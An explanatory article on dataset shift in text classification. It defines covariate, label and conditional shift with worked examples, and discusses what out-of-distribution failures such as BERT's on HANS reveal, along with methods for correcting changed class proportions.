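# Covariate shift and its violations in text models: input shift, label shift and what a failed out-of-distribution test shows

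## The ways in which the distribution of labelled text can change

Covariate shift is one of several ways in which the data a statistical model is used on can differ from the data it was trained on. The inputs occur in different proportions, but the relation between an input and its correct output stays the same. The term comes from statistics, and researchers in language processing use it when a model trained on one body of text is applied to another.

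The simplest such model is a text classifier, a program that takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a product review, or spam or legitimate for an email. Its developers have people label a collection of texts, called the training data, and adjust the program until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. They then run the classifier on other labelled texts, called the test data, and count how often it is right.

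For decades, researchers usually got test data by splitting one collection at random. The training and test data then differ only by chance, and the test measures in-distribution performance. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 449 papers on how language-processing models generalise. It describes a series of studies in which models with excellent scores on random splits did worse once the genre, topic or population of writers changed. Researchers check for such drops with out-of-distribution tests, which use test data from a different distribution. For example, they might train a sentiment classifier on film reviews and test it on restaurant reviews. The distribution behind the training data is the source, and the one behind the test data is the target.

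### One distribution, two factorisations

Write x for a text and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of drawing that text together with that label. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it into factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the left-hand split, we first draw a text and then a label for it. For reviews, p(x) describes how common each kind of review is, and p(y|x), the labelling rule, gives the probability of each label for a given review. The rule can be probabilistic, since two careful readers may disagree about a lukewarm review. In the right-hand split, we first draw a label and then a text from that class. Here p(y) gives the proportions of positive and negative reviews, and p(x|y) is the distribution of reviews within each class.

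Both splits hold for any data, but the choice between them matters when the distribution changes, because a change that leaves one factor alone will usually alter the others. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, base the choice on the direction of causation. In credit card fraud the customer's behaviour determines the label, so they write p(x)p(y|x). In medical diagnosis the disease produces the symptoms, so they write p(y)p(x|y). On their account, covariate shift can occur only in problems like fraud detection, where the input determines the label. Most language-processing papers drop this causal condition and keep the formula, and the definitions below do the same.

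### What can change

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "dataset shift" for any difference between the training and test joint distributions of inputs and labels. This definition is too broad to be useful on its own. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, points out that it would include a test distribution in which every binary label was flipped, even though the training and test tasks would then contradict each other. The narrower definitions therefore each hold part of the joint distribution fixed.

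Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a shop's website starts to prompt customers for more detail. Long reviews become more common, but readers would judge any particular review as before. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind, where the observed cases do not mirror the population. The sentence that Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote from him mentions only the change in the density of x. Later writers stated explicitly that p(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the first book on the subject, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but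 it does not change the risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, spammers might become more active and double the share of spam in an inbox, while spam and legitimate mail each read as they did before. Storkey calls this prior probability shift and also illustrates it with spam filtering. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) observes that covariate shift and label shift have both received a great deal of attention because each keeps one conditional distribution fixed, which makes them fairly easy to treat mathematically. Tractability is a good reason to study them, but it is not evidence that they are common.

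In a conditional shift, the labelling rule p(y|x) changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara, so the same words need different labels. Strict definitions also require p(x) to stay fixed. The broader definition, which covers any change in p(y|x), is more practical for text, because the labelling rule seldom changes without the texts changing too.

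Finally, p(x) and p(y|x) can change together, which Hupkes and colleagues call full shift. For example, a classifier for abusive language might learn from comments on a newspaper's site, labelled by the paper's staff. A games company might then test it on player chat that its own moderators labelled under different guidelines. Both the texts and the standard for calling them abusive would differ from those in training.

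Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention this last case mainly for completeness. They say it gets little attention in the literature because it is rarer than the others and, in their view, impossible to solve. Hupkes and colleagues are less pessimistic. If the target texts are new, the same text need not have contrary labels in training and testing, so a model might still handle the shift without retraining.

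The claim about rarity looks doubtful for language. Hupkes and colleagues concede in a footnote that a change in the texts often changes the labelling rule as well, for instance when the domain changes in a classification task. Their review still records such an experiment as covariate shift if the task is nominally the same, unless something specifies otherwise. This convention is reasonable for sorting several hundred papers. But it means that their finding that covariate shift is the most commonly considered shift in out-of-distribution research partly reflects what experimenters set out to vary, and doesn't establish that the labelling rule stayed the same.

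Michel also describes sub-population shift, in which source and target are mixtures of the same domains in different proportions. A corpus might shift from mostly American English to mostly British English, for example. Sub-population shift can fit more than one of the definitions above. If every domain shares one labelling rule, a new mixture changes p(x) at most, and the result is covariate shift. If the domains label the same text differently, the labelling rule for the whole mixture also changes, even though each domain's own rule stays the same.

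### Conflicting names

Authors disagree on what to call these changes, and sometimes on what the same term means. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one in which p(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that p(y|x) stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists half a dozen rival names for label shift.

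The worst conflict in terminology is over "label shift". The statistical literature uses it only for a change in class proportions with p(x|y) fixed, as *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also records, but Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y|x). In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead use "input distribution shifts" for changes in p(x) and "label distribution shifts" for changes in p(y). Their opening definitions do not specify what else may change.

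| What changes | What must stay fixed | Term used here | Other terms in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of texts | Nothing | Input-distribution shift | "Covariate shift", in the opening definition of Li and colleagues |
| Distribution of texts | Labelling rule | Covariate shift | Population drift |
| Proportions of the labels | Nothing | Label-distribution shift | Some authors say "label shift" loosely |
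| Proportions of the labels | Distribution of texts within each class | Label shift | Prior probability shift, prior shift, target shift, class-prior change, global drift |
| Labelling rule | Nothing; in strict definitions, the distribution of texts | Conditional shift | Concept shift, concept drift; "label shift" in Hupkes and colleagues |
| Distribution of texts and labelling rule | Nothing | Full shift | Often has no name |

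From here on, "label shift" has its statistical meaning, and a change in the labelling rule is a conditional shift, even if the paper that reported it used another term. Correcting for label shift adjusts for changes in how common each class is, but does not help when a phrase that was once a complaint has become a compliment.

### Inputs and labels usually move together

Under both covariate shift and label shift, the distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels usually both change, although each name suggests that only one of them does.

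Take reviews that differ only in length. In the source, half are short and half are long. Readers find 80% of the short ones positive and 40% of the long ones. The overall share of positive reviews is then

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%.

In the target only one review in five is short, and readers judge each kind exactly as before:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%.

If the share of positive labels falls by twelve points while the labelling rule p(y|x) stays the same, this is covariate shift in the strict sense, and the label proportions changed because the inputs did. A change in p(y) is therefore consistent with covariate shift. Under covariate shift, p(y) in the target is the average of p(y|x) over the target texts, so it stays the same only if that average happens to equal the average over the source texts.

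Li and colleagues are stricter. They list a fixed p(y) alongside a fixed p(y|x) among the assumptions behind covariate shift, so the review example would not qualify. This seems too narrow as a general definition, since it would exclude almost every case in which the kinds of text that become more or less common differ in how often they are positive, though it would appeal to an experimenter who wants to vary only the texts.

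Label shift could also produce the same twelve-point fall. Suppose the share of positive reviews drops to 48%, perhaps because the product got worse, while the proportion of short reviews within each class stays the same. Bayes' rule converts one factorisation into the other and gives the remaining figures.

| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, share of all | 50% | 20% | 45% |
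| Positive reviews, share of all | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Positive among short reviews | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Positive among long reviews | 40% | 40% | 29% |
| Short among positive reviews | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Short among negative reviews | 25% | 8% | 25% |

In the covariate-shift column, the labelling rule stays the same but the make-up of each class changes. Positive reviews, for example, were mostly short and are now mostly long. In the label-shift column, the make-up of each class stays the same but the labelling rule changes. The share of reviews that are positive falls from 80% to 71% among short reviews and from 40% to 29% among long ones. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes more generally that a fixed p(x|y) does not guarantee a fixed p(y|x).

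Label shift therefore normally causes a conditional shift, but a uniform one. The odds that a review is positive fall by the same factor, about 0.62, for both short and long reviews. The exception is a task in which the text fully determines the label. Multiplying the odds by a constant doesn't change a probability of zero or one, so the probability of each label given the text stays the same when the label proportions change. Such a case meets the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift.

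The overall figure of 48% is not enough to tell which column applies, but labels broken down by length would be. Unlabelled target texts may not be enough. If 45% of them are short, label shift implies that 48% of the reviews are positive, while covariate shift implies 58%, and the texts are consistent with both. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* states more generally that, under the assumptions it works with, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift.

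### Why the kind of change matters for judging a failure

Hupkes and colleagues describe some researchers as taking a failure on out-of-distribution data as proof that a model never learned the task it appeared to have learned. Whether that conclusion follows depends on which part of the distribution changed. If the labelling rule stayed the same, the model's errors may count against it, subject to further conditions on what the source data could have taught. If the rule changed, some of the errors are expected, because a model that had learned the source rule perfectly would make them too. For example, a classifier that had perfectly learned to label software reviews would treat "it doesn't run" as a complaint in a mascara review, where it is praise.

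## When a failure under covariate shift counts against the model

Covariate shift looks like the fairest setting for an out-of-distribution test, because only the texts change and the task stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues hold that such a test can show whether a model has learned the underlying task from the source data alone. A failure then seems to prove that it has not. Written out in full, that inference needs four premises:

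- The labelling rule p(y|x) is the same in the source and the target.
- Every kind of text in the target has some chance of occurring in the source.
- The source data determine the right answers for the target texts.
- The target is no noisier than the source, meaning that careful readers agree on its labels about as often.

If all four premises are true, a model that had learned the task would do about as well on the target as on the source, so a much lower score on the target is good evidence that the model did not learn it. Covariate shift guarantees only that the labelling rule is unchanged, so the other three premises can still fail.

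### Errors that were there before the shift

Let e(x) be the probability that a model's answer to text x is wrong. This depends only on the model and the labelling rule, so under covariate shift it has the same value in the source and the target. Write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for the probability of the text in each. The model's error rate on the target is then

target error = Σ p_T(x) e(x) = Σ p_S(x) × [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × e(x),

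where the sums run over all texts. The fraction in square brackets is the density ratio, which is how much more probable a text is in the target than in the source. In words, the target error is the source average of error times density ratio. The second step divides by p_S(x), so it works only if every target text has some probability in the source.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of texts of a common type and 40% of texts of a rare type. The common type makes up 95% of the source texts and the rare type 5%, while the target is an even mix of the two.

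| Type of text | Share of source | Share of target | Density ratio | Error rate | Adds to source error | Adds to target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 50% | 0.53 | 2% | 1.9 points | 1 point |
| Rare | 5% | 50% | 10 | 40% | 2.0 points | 20 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 3.9% | 21% |

The error rate rises from 3.9% to 21%, although the classifier treats every text exactly as it did before. The weakness already existed in the source data, where 5% of the texts accounted for slightly more than half of the errors, but it was hard to see because the overall error rate was low.

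A developer could have found the problem without any target data. A random test set of 1,000 source texts would contain about 50 rare ones, with about 20 errors among them, and scoring the two types separately would have shown the gap. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a stratified evaluation. It requires the developer to guess which types to separate and to have enough examples of each. If a type makes up one source text in 10,000, a test set of 10,000 will contain about one example of it, which is too few to estimate the error rate. An out-of-distribution test that contains many such texts can measure a weakness that an ordinary test set is too small to reveal.

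### Texts that are hard for people too

The 40% error rate on the rare type might not be a weakness in the model. Suppose careful readers all agree about the common texts but split 60 to 40 over each rare one. The best any classifier can do with a rare text is give the majority label, which will still be wrong 40% of the time. Even a perfect model would then have an error rate of 2% on the source and 20% on the target.

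These failures are expected, even though the labelling rule has not changed. Part of the error comes from randomness in the labels, and no model can remove it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, call this part by its standard statistical name, irreducible error.

The classifier in the example was 1.9 points above the lowest attainable error on the source texts and is only 1 point above it on the target texts, even though its score fell by 17 points. A drop in score is therefore a poor measure of what a model failed to learn. The gap between the model's error and the lowest attainable error on the same texts is a better one. Estimating the lowest attainable error requires several independent labels per text, which many test sets lack. Human accuracy is a rough substitute, though a model can sometimes be more accurate than a hurried annotator.

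### When the model cannot represent the rule

A developer who knows which texts to expect in the target might give more weight to those that are rare in the training data. Whether this helps depends on the model class, the set of labelling rules that a design can express with some setting of its parameters. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira studied maximum likelihood training, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. He showed that if the model class does not contain the true rule, then with enough data the best weight for each training example is its density ratio. If it does, training without weights already converges to the true rule.

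A classifier that uses only which words a review contains, and not their order, cannot distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", so it has to give both the same label. If nine out of ten such reviews in the source are "good, not bad", its best option is to label them all positive, with a 10% error rate. If only two out of ten are "good, not bad" in the target, the error rate there is 80%. Weighting the source reviews by their density ratios, 0.22 for "good, not bad" and 8 for "bad, not good", would make the classifier label them all negative and reduce its target error to 20%. A classifier that uses word order gets both right and gains nothing from the weights.

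Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof of why a model class that contains the true rule needs no weights. Let θ* be the parameters that reproduce the true rule, and θ any others. For every text x,

E[log p_θ*(y|x)] − E[log p_θ(y|x)] ≥ 0,

where the average runs over labels drawn from the true rule. The difference on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is never negative. Because θ* is at least as good as any rival on each text separately, it is also at least as good on any mixture of texts, including the target. In linear regression, Tian adds, the target error exceeds the noise by an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples.

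In the word-order example, therefore, 60 points of the 80% target error come from a compromise that suited the source mixture, and the other 20 come from a design that ignores word order. Only those 20 points reflect something the classifier could not have learned from any mixture of reviews.

Today's large neural networks can express a very wide range of rules, but this does not ensure that they will cope with covariate shift without help. The guarantee holds only as the training data grow without limit, and it assumes that the source singles out one setting of the parameters, or at least one rule for all the texts in question. A flexible model makes that assumption harder to satisfy, because more of the rules it can express will fit the same data.

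### Texts that the source never contains

For texts with zero probability in the source, the density ratio divides by zero. Chen and Xia show that the problem lies in the concept of an unchanged labelling rule as well as in the formula. A labelling rule is a conditional probability, p(y|x) = p(x, y)/p(x). If a text cannot occur in the source, p(x, y) and p(x) are both zero, so any value of p(y|x) is consistent with the source distribution. The source distribution therefore determines the rule only on its support, roughly the set of texts the source can produce. When the target includes texts outside that set, the average disagreement between the source and target rules over the target texts is arbitrary.

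Suppose a developer trains a classifier on English reviews and tests it on Portuguese ones. The source distribution has no labelling rule for Portuguese reviews, so "the labelling rule did not change" is empty as a statement about the two distributions. The developer may reasonably claim that bilingual readers would judge both by one standard, but that is a claim about the readers, and the English data provide no evidence for or against it. If the classifier fails, it lacks an ability the developer wanted, but it may still have learned everything it could have learned from the English data.

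The boundary of the support is difficult to find for natural text. Almost every long text is unique, so we cannot tell from a training set whether a new kind of text had probability zero or one in a billion under the training distribution. A learner that has seen no example is in much the same position in either case, although the two are mathematically distinct.

Chen and Xia address this by comparing the label distribution at each target point with the distributions at nearby source points. They match the points by optimal transport, which finds the plan for moving one input distribution onto the other with the least total movement. They add an entropy term to the quantity being minimized, which spreads the plan out slightly and makes it unique. The minimum, including this term, measures the shift in the inputs. To measure conditional shift, they compute the distance between the source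 and target label distributions for each matched pair and average these distances over the plan. The calculation never uses the source rule at a point outside the source's support.

From the two measures they derive an upper limit on target error:

target error ≤ source error + a × input shift + b × conditional shift.

The factors a and b depend on how steeply the model's output and the loss function can change. An earlier limit by Zhao and colleagues (2019) also had a term for disagreement between the two labelling rules. That term is undefined when the supports differ, and nobody can estimate it from samples.

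However, the new measure can report a conditional shift even when no text has changed its label. Under pure covariate shift, it may match a target text with a different source text that has a different label. This could happen often in language, since "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" would be close together on many measures of distance between texts.

Chen and Xia experimented on a table of enzyme mutations, two sets of images and synthetic data, but not on text. The enzyme data come from a prediction contest in which thousands of entrants struggled to get useful results on new enzyme families. Chen and Xia trained on 60 families, tested on 120 others and attributed the failures mainly to conditional shift, which suggests that the entrants' models were not the main cause. For the images, they measured distance in the model's internal representation. If researchers did the same for text,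 the measured size of a shift would depend on the model under test.

### Training data that fit both a shortcut and the rule

The premise that the source data determine the right answers is the hardest to check. The best-known test case is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They built it for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Hupkes and colleagues list HANS among the challenge sets that deliberately address covariate shift.

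The source data in this case is MNLI, a collection of 392,702 labelled training pairs that crowd workers helped to write. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on it learned shortcuts, such as answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. This shortcut correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". Two narrower shortcuts predict entailment when the second sentence is an unbroken string of words from the first, or a complete grammatical unit within it.

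Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted how many training pairs support each one and how many contradict it.

| Shortcut: the first sentence entails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken string of its words | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete grammatical unit in it | 1,004 | 58 |

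Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. The 261 contradicting pairs are weaker evidence than they look, because 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those 133 pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first shortcut.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of them. Pairs where the shortcuts fail make up about 0.07% of MNLI's training data, so if they count as a single type of text, their density ratio is roughly 750. Following the word-overlap shortcut everywhere would lower a model's MNLI accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the model would get half of HANS wrong.

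The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained did almost exactly that. They scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI. On HANS they nearly always answered "entailment", and where that was wrong their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of them was BERT, a network pre-trained on a very large body of text and the state of the art at the time. It scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". These models date from 2019, but the question of what to blame for such a failure applies to newer models too.

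Label noise explains little of the failure. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. But three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97%, which suggests that the answers are clear to a careful reader. The crowd workers were also about equally accurate where the answer was entailment (75%) and where it was not (77%). The models' errors fell almost entirely in one of these two groups, which is the pattern expected from a shortcut rather than from ambiguous examples.

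McCoy and colleagues also tried to keep their test verbs within the support of the training data. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern a test pair requires, because they thought it arguably unfair to test a model on a use of "believe" that it was not trained on.

The remaining possible causes are the training data and the models' design, and McCoy and colleagues found evidence that both contributed. SPINN, a model that receives each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input, did better on some of the pairs than two other models with the same training data. MNLI must therefore contain some signal that a suitable design can use. Earlier work had shown that BERT could match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet it failed every swapped pair. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had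 the grammatical knowledge, but that MNLI did not make clear how to apply it to inference. They attributed the failure mainly to the data, and most of the models improved sharply once the training set included pairs like those in HANS.

### The same training, different rules

If the training data fit both a shortcut and the intended rule, something other than the data must determine which one the model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether chance does. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pre-trained network, varying only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

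The 100 models had similar accuracy on MNLI, from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. But on HANS sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

D'Amour and colleagues call this condition underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out source data. They distinguish this from a structural conflict between source and target, which they illustrate with a skin cancer classifier. Doctors had drawn surgical ink around suspicious lesions in the training photographs. Their judgement may have rested on information outside the image, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs has to use the ink, and it will go wrong on unmarked skin. A better learner would fail in the same way. When a procedure is underspecified,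 by contrast, a model with the intended rule would have scored just as well on the source, but nothing in the procedure favoured it.

In practice, underspecification shows up as repeated training runs failing to different degrees. HANS gives mixed evidence of it. Results varied widely on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, though even the best run, at 66%, was only modestly better than guessing. On passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers", no run got above 4%. That uniform failure could come from a structural conflict or from a bias that all 100 runs shared because they started from the same pre-trained network.

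The variation seems to reflect different solutions rather than just noise around a single one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models by Juneja and colleagues. The models that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lay in separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between them. The first group used grammatical features, while the second treated each sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

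A failure in one training run is therefore weak evidence about a model's design. One BERT model scored 0% on swapped pairs, but another trained with a different random seed did noticeably better. The first model was bad at those pairs, but its score did not show that BERT could not learn to handle them from MNLI.

### Tests with a guarantee that the data suffice

One way to tell whether the model is at fault is to build a test for which the training data provably contain enough information to pass it. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) call such a test fair in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They argue that without this guarantee, nobody can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from a gap in the data that no model could overcome.

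Their definition applies to tasks with a tree structure, in which the answer for a whole sentence follows step by step from the answers for its parts. They define a simple baseline learner that receives the tree and the correct value at every point in it. For each operation in the tree, the learner memorises which output goes with which inputs. The training data are fair if this learner ends up with the complete rule, which happens if every operation has appeared with every input it can receive.

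Geiger and colleagues illustrate a fair test with eight logical sentences of the form "if A then B", where A is true or false, and B is a truth value that may or may not be negated. Four of the eight are enough for training, provided that "if–then" appears with all four combinations of truth values, and that negation and its absence each appear with both truth values. The model can then work out the other four sentences. If the training data omitted one combination, several rules would fit the data, and a wrong answer on that combination would not count against the model. By this standard, they judge some earlier tests unfair, including one that withheld every example of a certain logical law and then tested models on it.

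Their main experiment used artificial sentence pairs containing "every", "some", "no" and "not every", with optional negation, adjectives and adverbs. A theorem prover labeled the pairs. The models trained on 500,000 pairs, which met the fairness condition with as little redundancy as possible. They also received the correct relation between the matching phrases within each pair. The baseline learner solved the task perfectly. The table gives the average accuracy of six neural models over five runs, on a test where guessing would score 33%.

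| Model | How it handles the two sentences | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | Averages the word vectors of each | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| TreeNN | Builds each up along its own tree | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM encoder | Reads each word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Attention LSTM | Reads word by word and aligns words across the two | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | Combines both along one shared tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
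| CompTreeNTN | The same, with a richer way of combining | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The four general-purpose models failed, and doubling the size of their internal representations made almost no difference. Geiger and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture, because three of the four models compress each sentence separately before comparing them, and the fourth can align words but cannot build the comparison step by step. Withholding the labels for phrases made the task unfair, so the researchers expected all six models to fail, and all six did.

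This is a much cleaner case against a learning method than HANS. However, all the models are small networks from before large pre-trained ones became widespread, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The fairness criterion also guarantees only that one particular learner can succeed, and that learner already knows the tree. The same 500,000 pairs would be far from enough for a learner that treated every sentence as an unrelated item. Data determine an answer only relative to the set of rules a learner can consider, and the criterion assumes that this set contains only rules that follow the tree.

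Nobody can certify MNLI and HANS in this way, because English has no agreed tree of operations with a known list of inputs for each, and MNLI labels sentence pairs but not their parts. By Geiger and colleagues' standard, the failure on HANS therefore does not show whether the models or the data were at fault.

### Whether people set the standard

Others think ambiguous training data don't excuse the failure, because choosing the right rule from ambiguous data is a large part of learning a language. On this view, a model that relies on word overlap rather than grammar has the wrong inductive biases. People also learn language from limited and uneven examples, and McCoy and colleagues point out that they tend to arrive at similar generalisations despite hearing very different things as children, whereas 100 copies of BERT trained on identical examples generalised differently. Hupkes and colleagues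 consider human generalisation a useful reference point because modelling natural language requires the same kind of generalisation.

The argument is a good criticism of BERT's design. BERT had evidently picked up much grammar in pre-training, and a learner with more human-like preferences would have used it. But the argument is weaker as a comparison of what people and BERT learned from the same data. The people who took the HANS test did not learn what "entailment" means from 392,702 labelled pairs. They had spoken the language for years and had read instructions for the task. BERT had to infer the task from the labels, which fitted word overlap almost as well as entailment.

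The disagreement is also partly about what the failure counts against. If a company wants to check whether one document supports another, a model that confuses who paid whom is unfit for the job, whatever its training data contained. A researcher who wants to know whether an architecture can learn inference needs sufficient training data and more than one training run. HANS is strong evidence that the models of 2019 were unfit for the company's purpose. For the researcher, it shows that those models, when trained on MNLI, usually learned something close to a shortcut, but it doesn't show how much better a learner could have done with the same examples.

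## Changes in class proportions, and which text tasks they fit

A classifier's score can fall even if it handles each class as well as before. Suppose a developer builds a filter for toxic comments on a website, using equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments from the site's hand-labelled archive for training and testing. The filter labels 90% of each class correctly. On the live site, only 5% of comments are toxic. Because the developer picked comments by label alone, the comments within each class read the same in the test set as on the site. Only the class proportions differ, so this is label shift.

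| Out of 1,000 comments | Test set, 50% toxic | Live site, 5% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Recall (share of toxic comments that the filter flags) | 90% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flagged comments that are toxic) | 90% | 32% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 90% | 47% |

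Whether the filter appears to fail depends on the metric. Accuracy and recall are unchanged, but moderators will find that two out of three flagged comments are harmless. The filter has always flagged one in ten harmless comments, and there are now many more harmless comments.

Accuracy stays the same here only because the filter is equally good on both classes. If it labelled 95% of toxic and 80% of harmless comments correctly, its accuracy would fall from 87.5% to about 81%. High accuracy also doesn't show that the filter works, since a program that never flagged anything would label 95% of the comments on the live site correctly.

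### Correcting the probabilities

Many classifiers give a probability for each class. Suppose the filter's probabilities are accurate on the source, so that 90% of the comments with a score of 0.9 are toxic there. Bayes' rule holds in both distributions:

p_S(x|y) = p_S(y|x) p_S(x) / p_S(y)

p_T(x|y) = p_T(y|x) p_T(x) / p_T(y)

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal, which gives

p_T(y|x) = [p_S(x) / p_T(x)] × [p_T(y) / p_S(y)] × p_S(y|x).

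The first ratio is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The correction therefore multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its target proportion to its source proportion, then rescales the results. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) derive this formula in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* and describe it as well known.

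For a comment with a score of 0.9, the toxic weight is 0.9 × 5/50 = 0.09 and the harmless weight is 0.1 × 95/50 = 0.19. The corrected probability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.19), or about 0.32. This matches the precision on the live site because the arithmetic is the same. A group of comments that was 90% toxic in the source is 32% toxic in the target.

A developer who wants as few errors as possible should flag a comment only if its corrected probability is above 0.5, which requires an original score above 0.95. The filter will then raise fewer false alarms but miss more toxic comments. With two classes, the correction never changes how the filter ranks comments, so it cannot make the filter better at distinguishing toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

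Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial numerical data with two overlapping classes, using a small neural network trained on equal numbers of each. When the first class made up 10% of the target, correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When it made up 40% or 60%, the gain was at most 0.2 points.

### Estimating the target proportions

Usually nobody has labelled the live comments, so the developer does not know that 5% are toxic. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover the proportions from the classifier's own predictions. Under label shift, the filter flags 90% of toxic and 10% of harmless comments on the site, just as it did on held-out source data. If π is the toxic share, then

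share flagged = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π).

The filter flags 14% of live comments. Solving 0.14 = 0.1 + 0.8π gives π = 5%, whereas counting the flags would give 14%. With more classes, each predicted label has its own equation, with coefficients from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to texts of each class.

Saerens and colleagues had already called this method the standard procedure, and Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used it in 1966. Lipton and colleagues' contribution includes a proof that, under three conditions, the estimate converges to the true proportions as the samples grow, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate.

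The first is label shift itself. Suppose harmless comments on the site are more heated than those in the archive, and the filter flags 12% of them instead of 10%. It will then flag 15.9% of all comments, and the developer will estimate that 7.4% are toxic. The developer cannot detect this mistake from the share of flagged comments.

Second, every class in the target must also occur in the source. If advertisements start to appear on the site and the source had no class for them, the equations will count them as toxic or harmless.

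Third, the confusion matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this means that the filter must flag them at different rates. A filter that flags half of each class will flag half of all comments whatever the toxic share is. If the two rates are close, the filter is nearly useless for estimating the toxic share, because the calculation divides sampling error by the difference between them. With 500 live comments, the standard error of the estimated share is about 2 percentage points for the filter in the example, but about 22 for one that flags 55% of toxic and 45% of harmless comments.

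Saerens and colleagues proposed an iterative method that uses the classifier's probabilities rather than its final labels. It starts from the source proportions, corrects every probability as above, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new proportions, and repeats these steps until the proportions settle. On their artificial data, where the true share was 10%, this method estimated 14.7%, compared with 18.1% from the confusion matrix. But it needs reasonably accurate initial probabilities.

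### When something other than the class proportions changes

González and colleagues tested these estimators on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained classifiers on 5,000 reviews at a time and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of up to several hundred. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the six methods.

| Change from source to target | Counting positive predictions | Count corrected by the confusion matrix | Averaging the probabilities | Iterative method |
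|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share changes by 50 points | 17 | 9 | 16 | 3 |
| Electronics to books, half positive in both | 11 | 15 | 7 | 20 |
| Books to electronics, half positive in both | 7 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Share of books rises by 50 points, positive share rises from 50% to 75% | 9 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Electronics to books, positive share rises from 50% to 75% | 23 | 23 | 21 | 24 |

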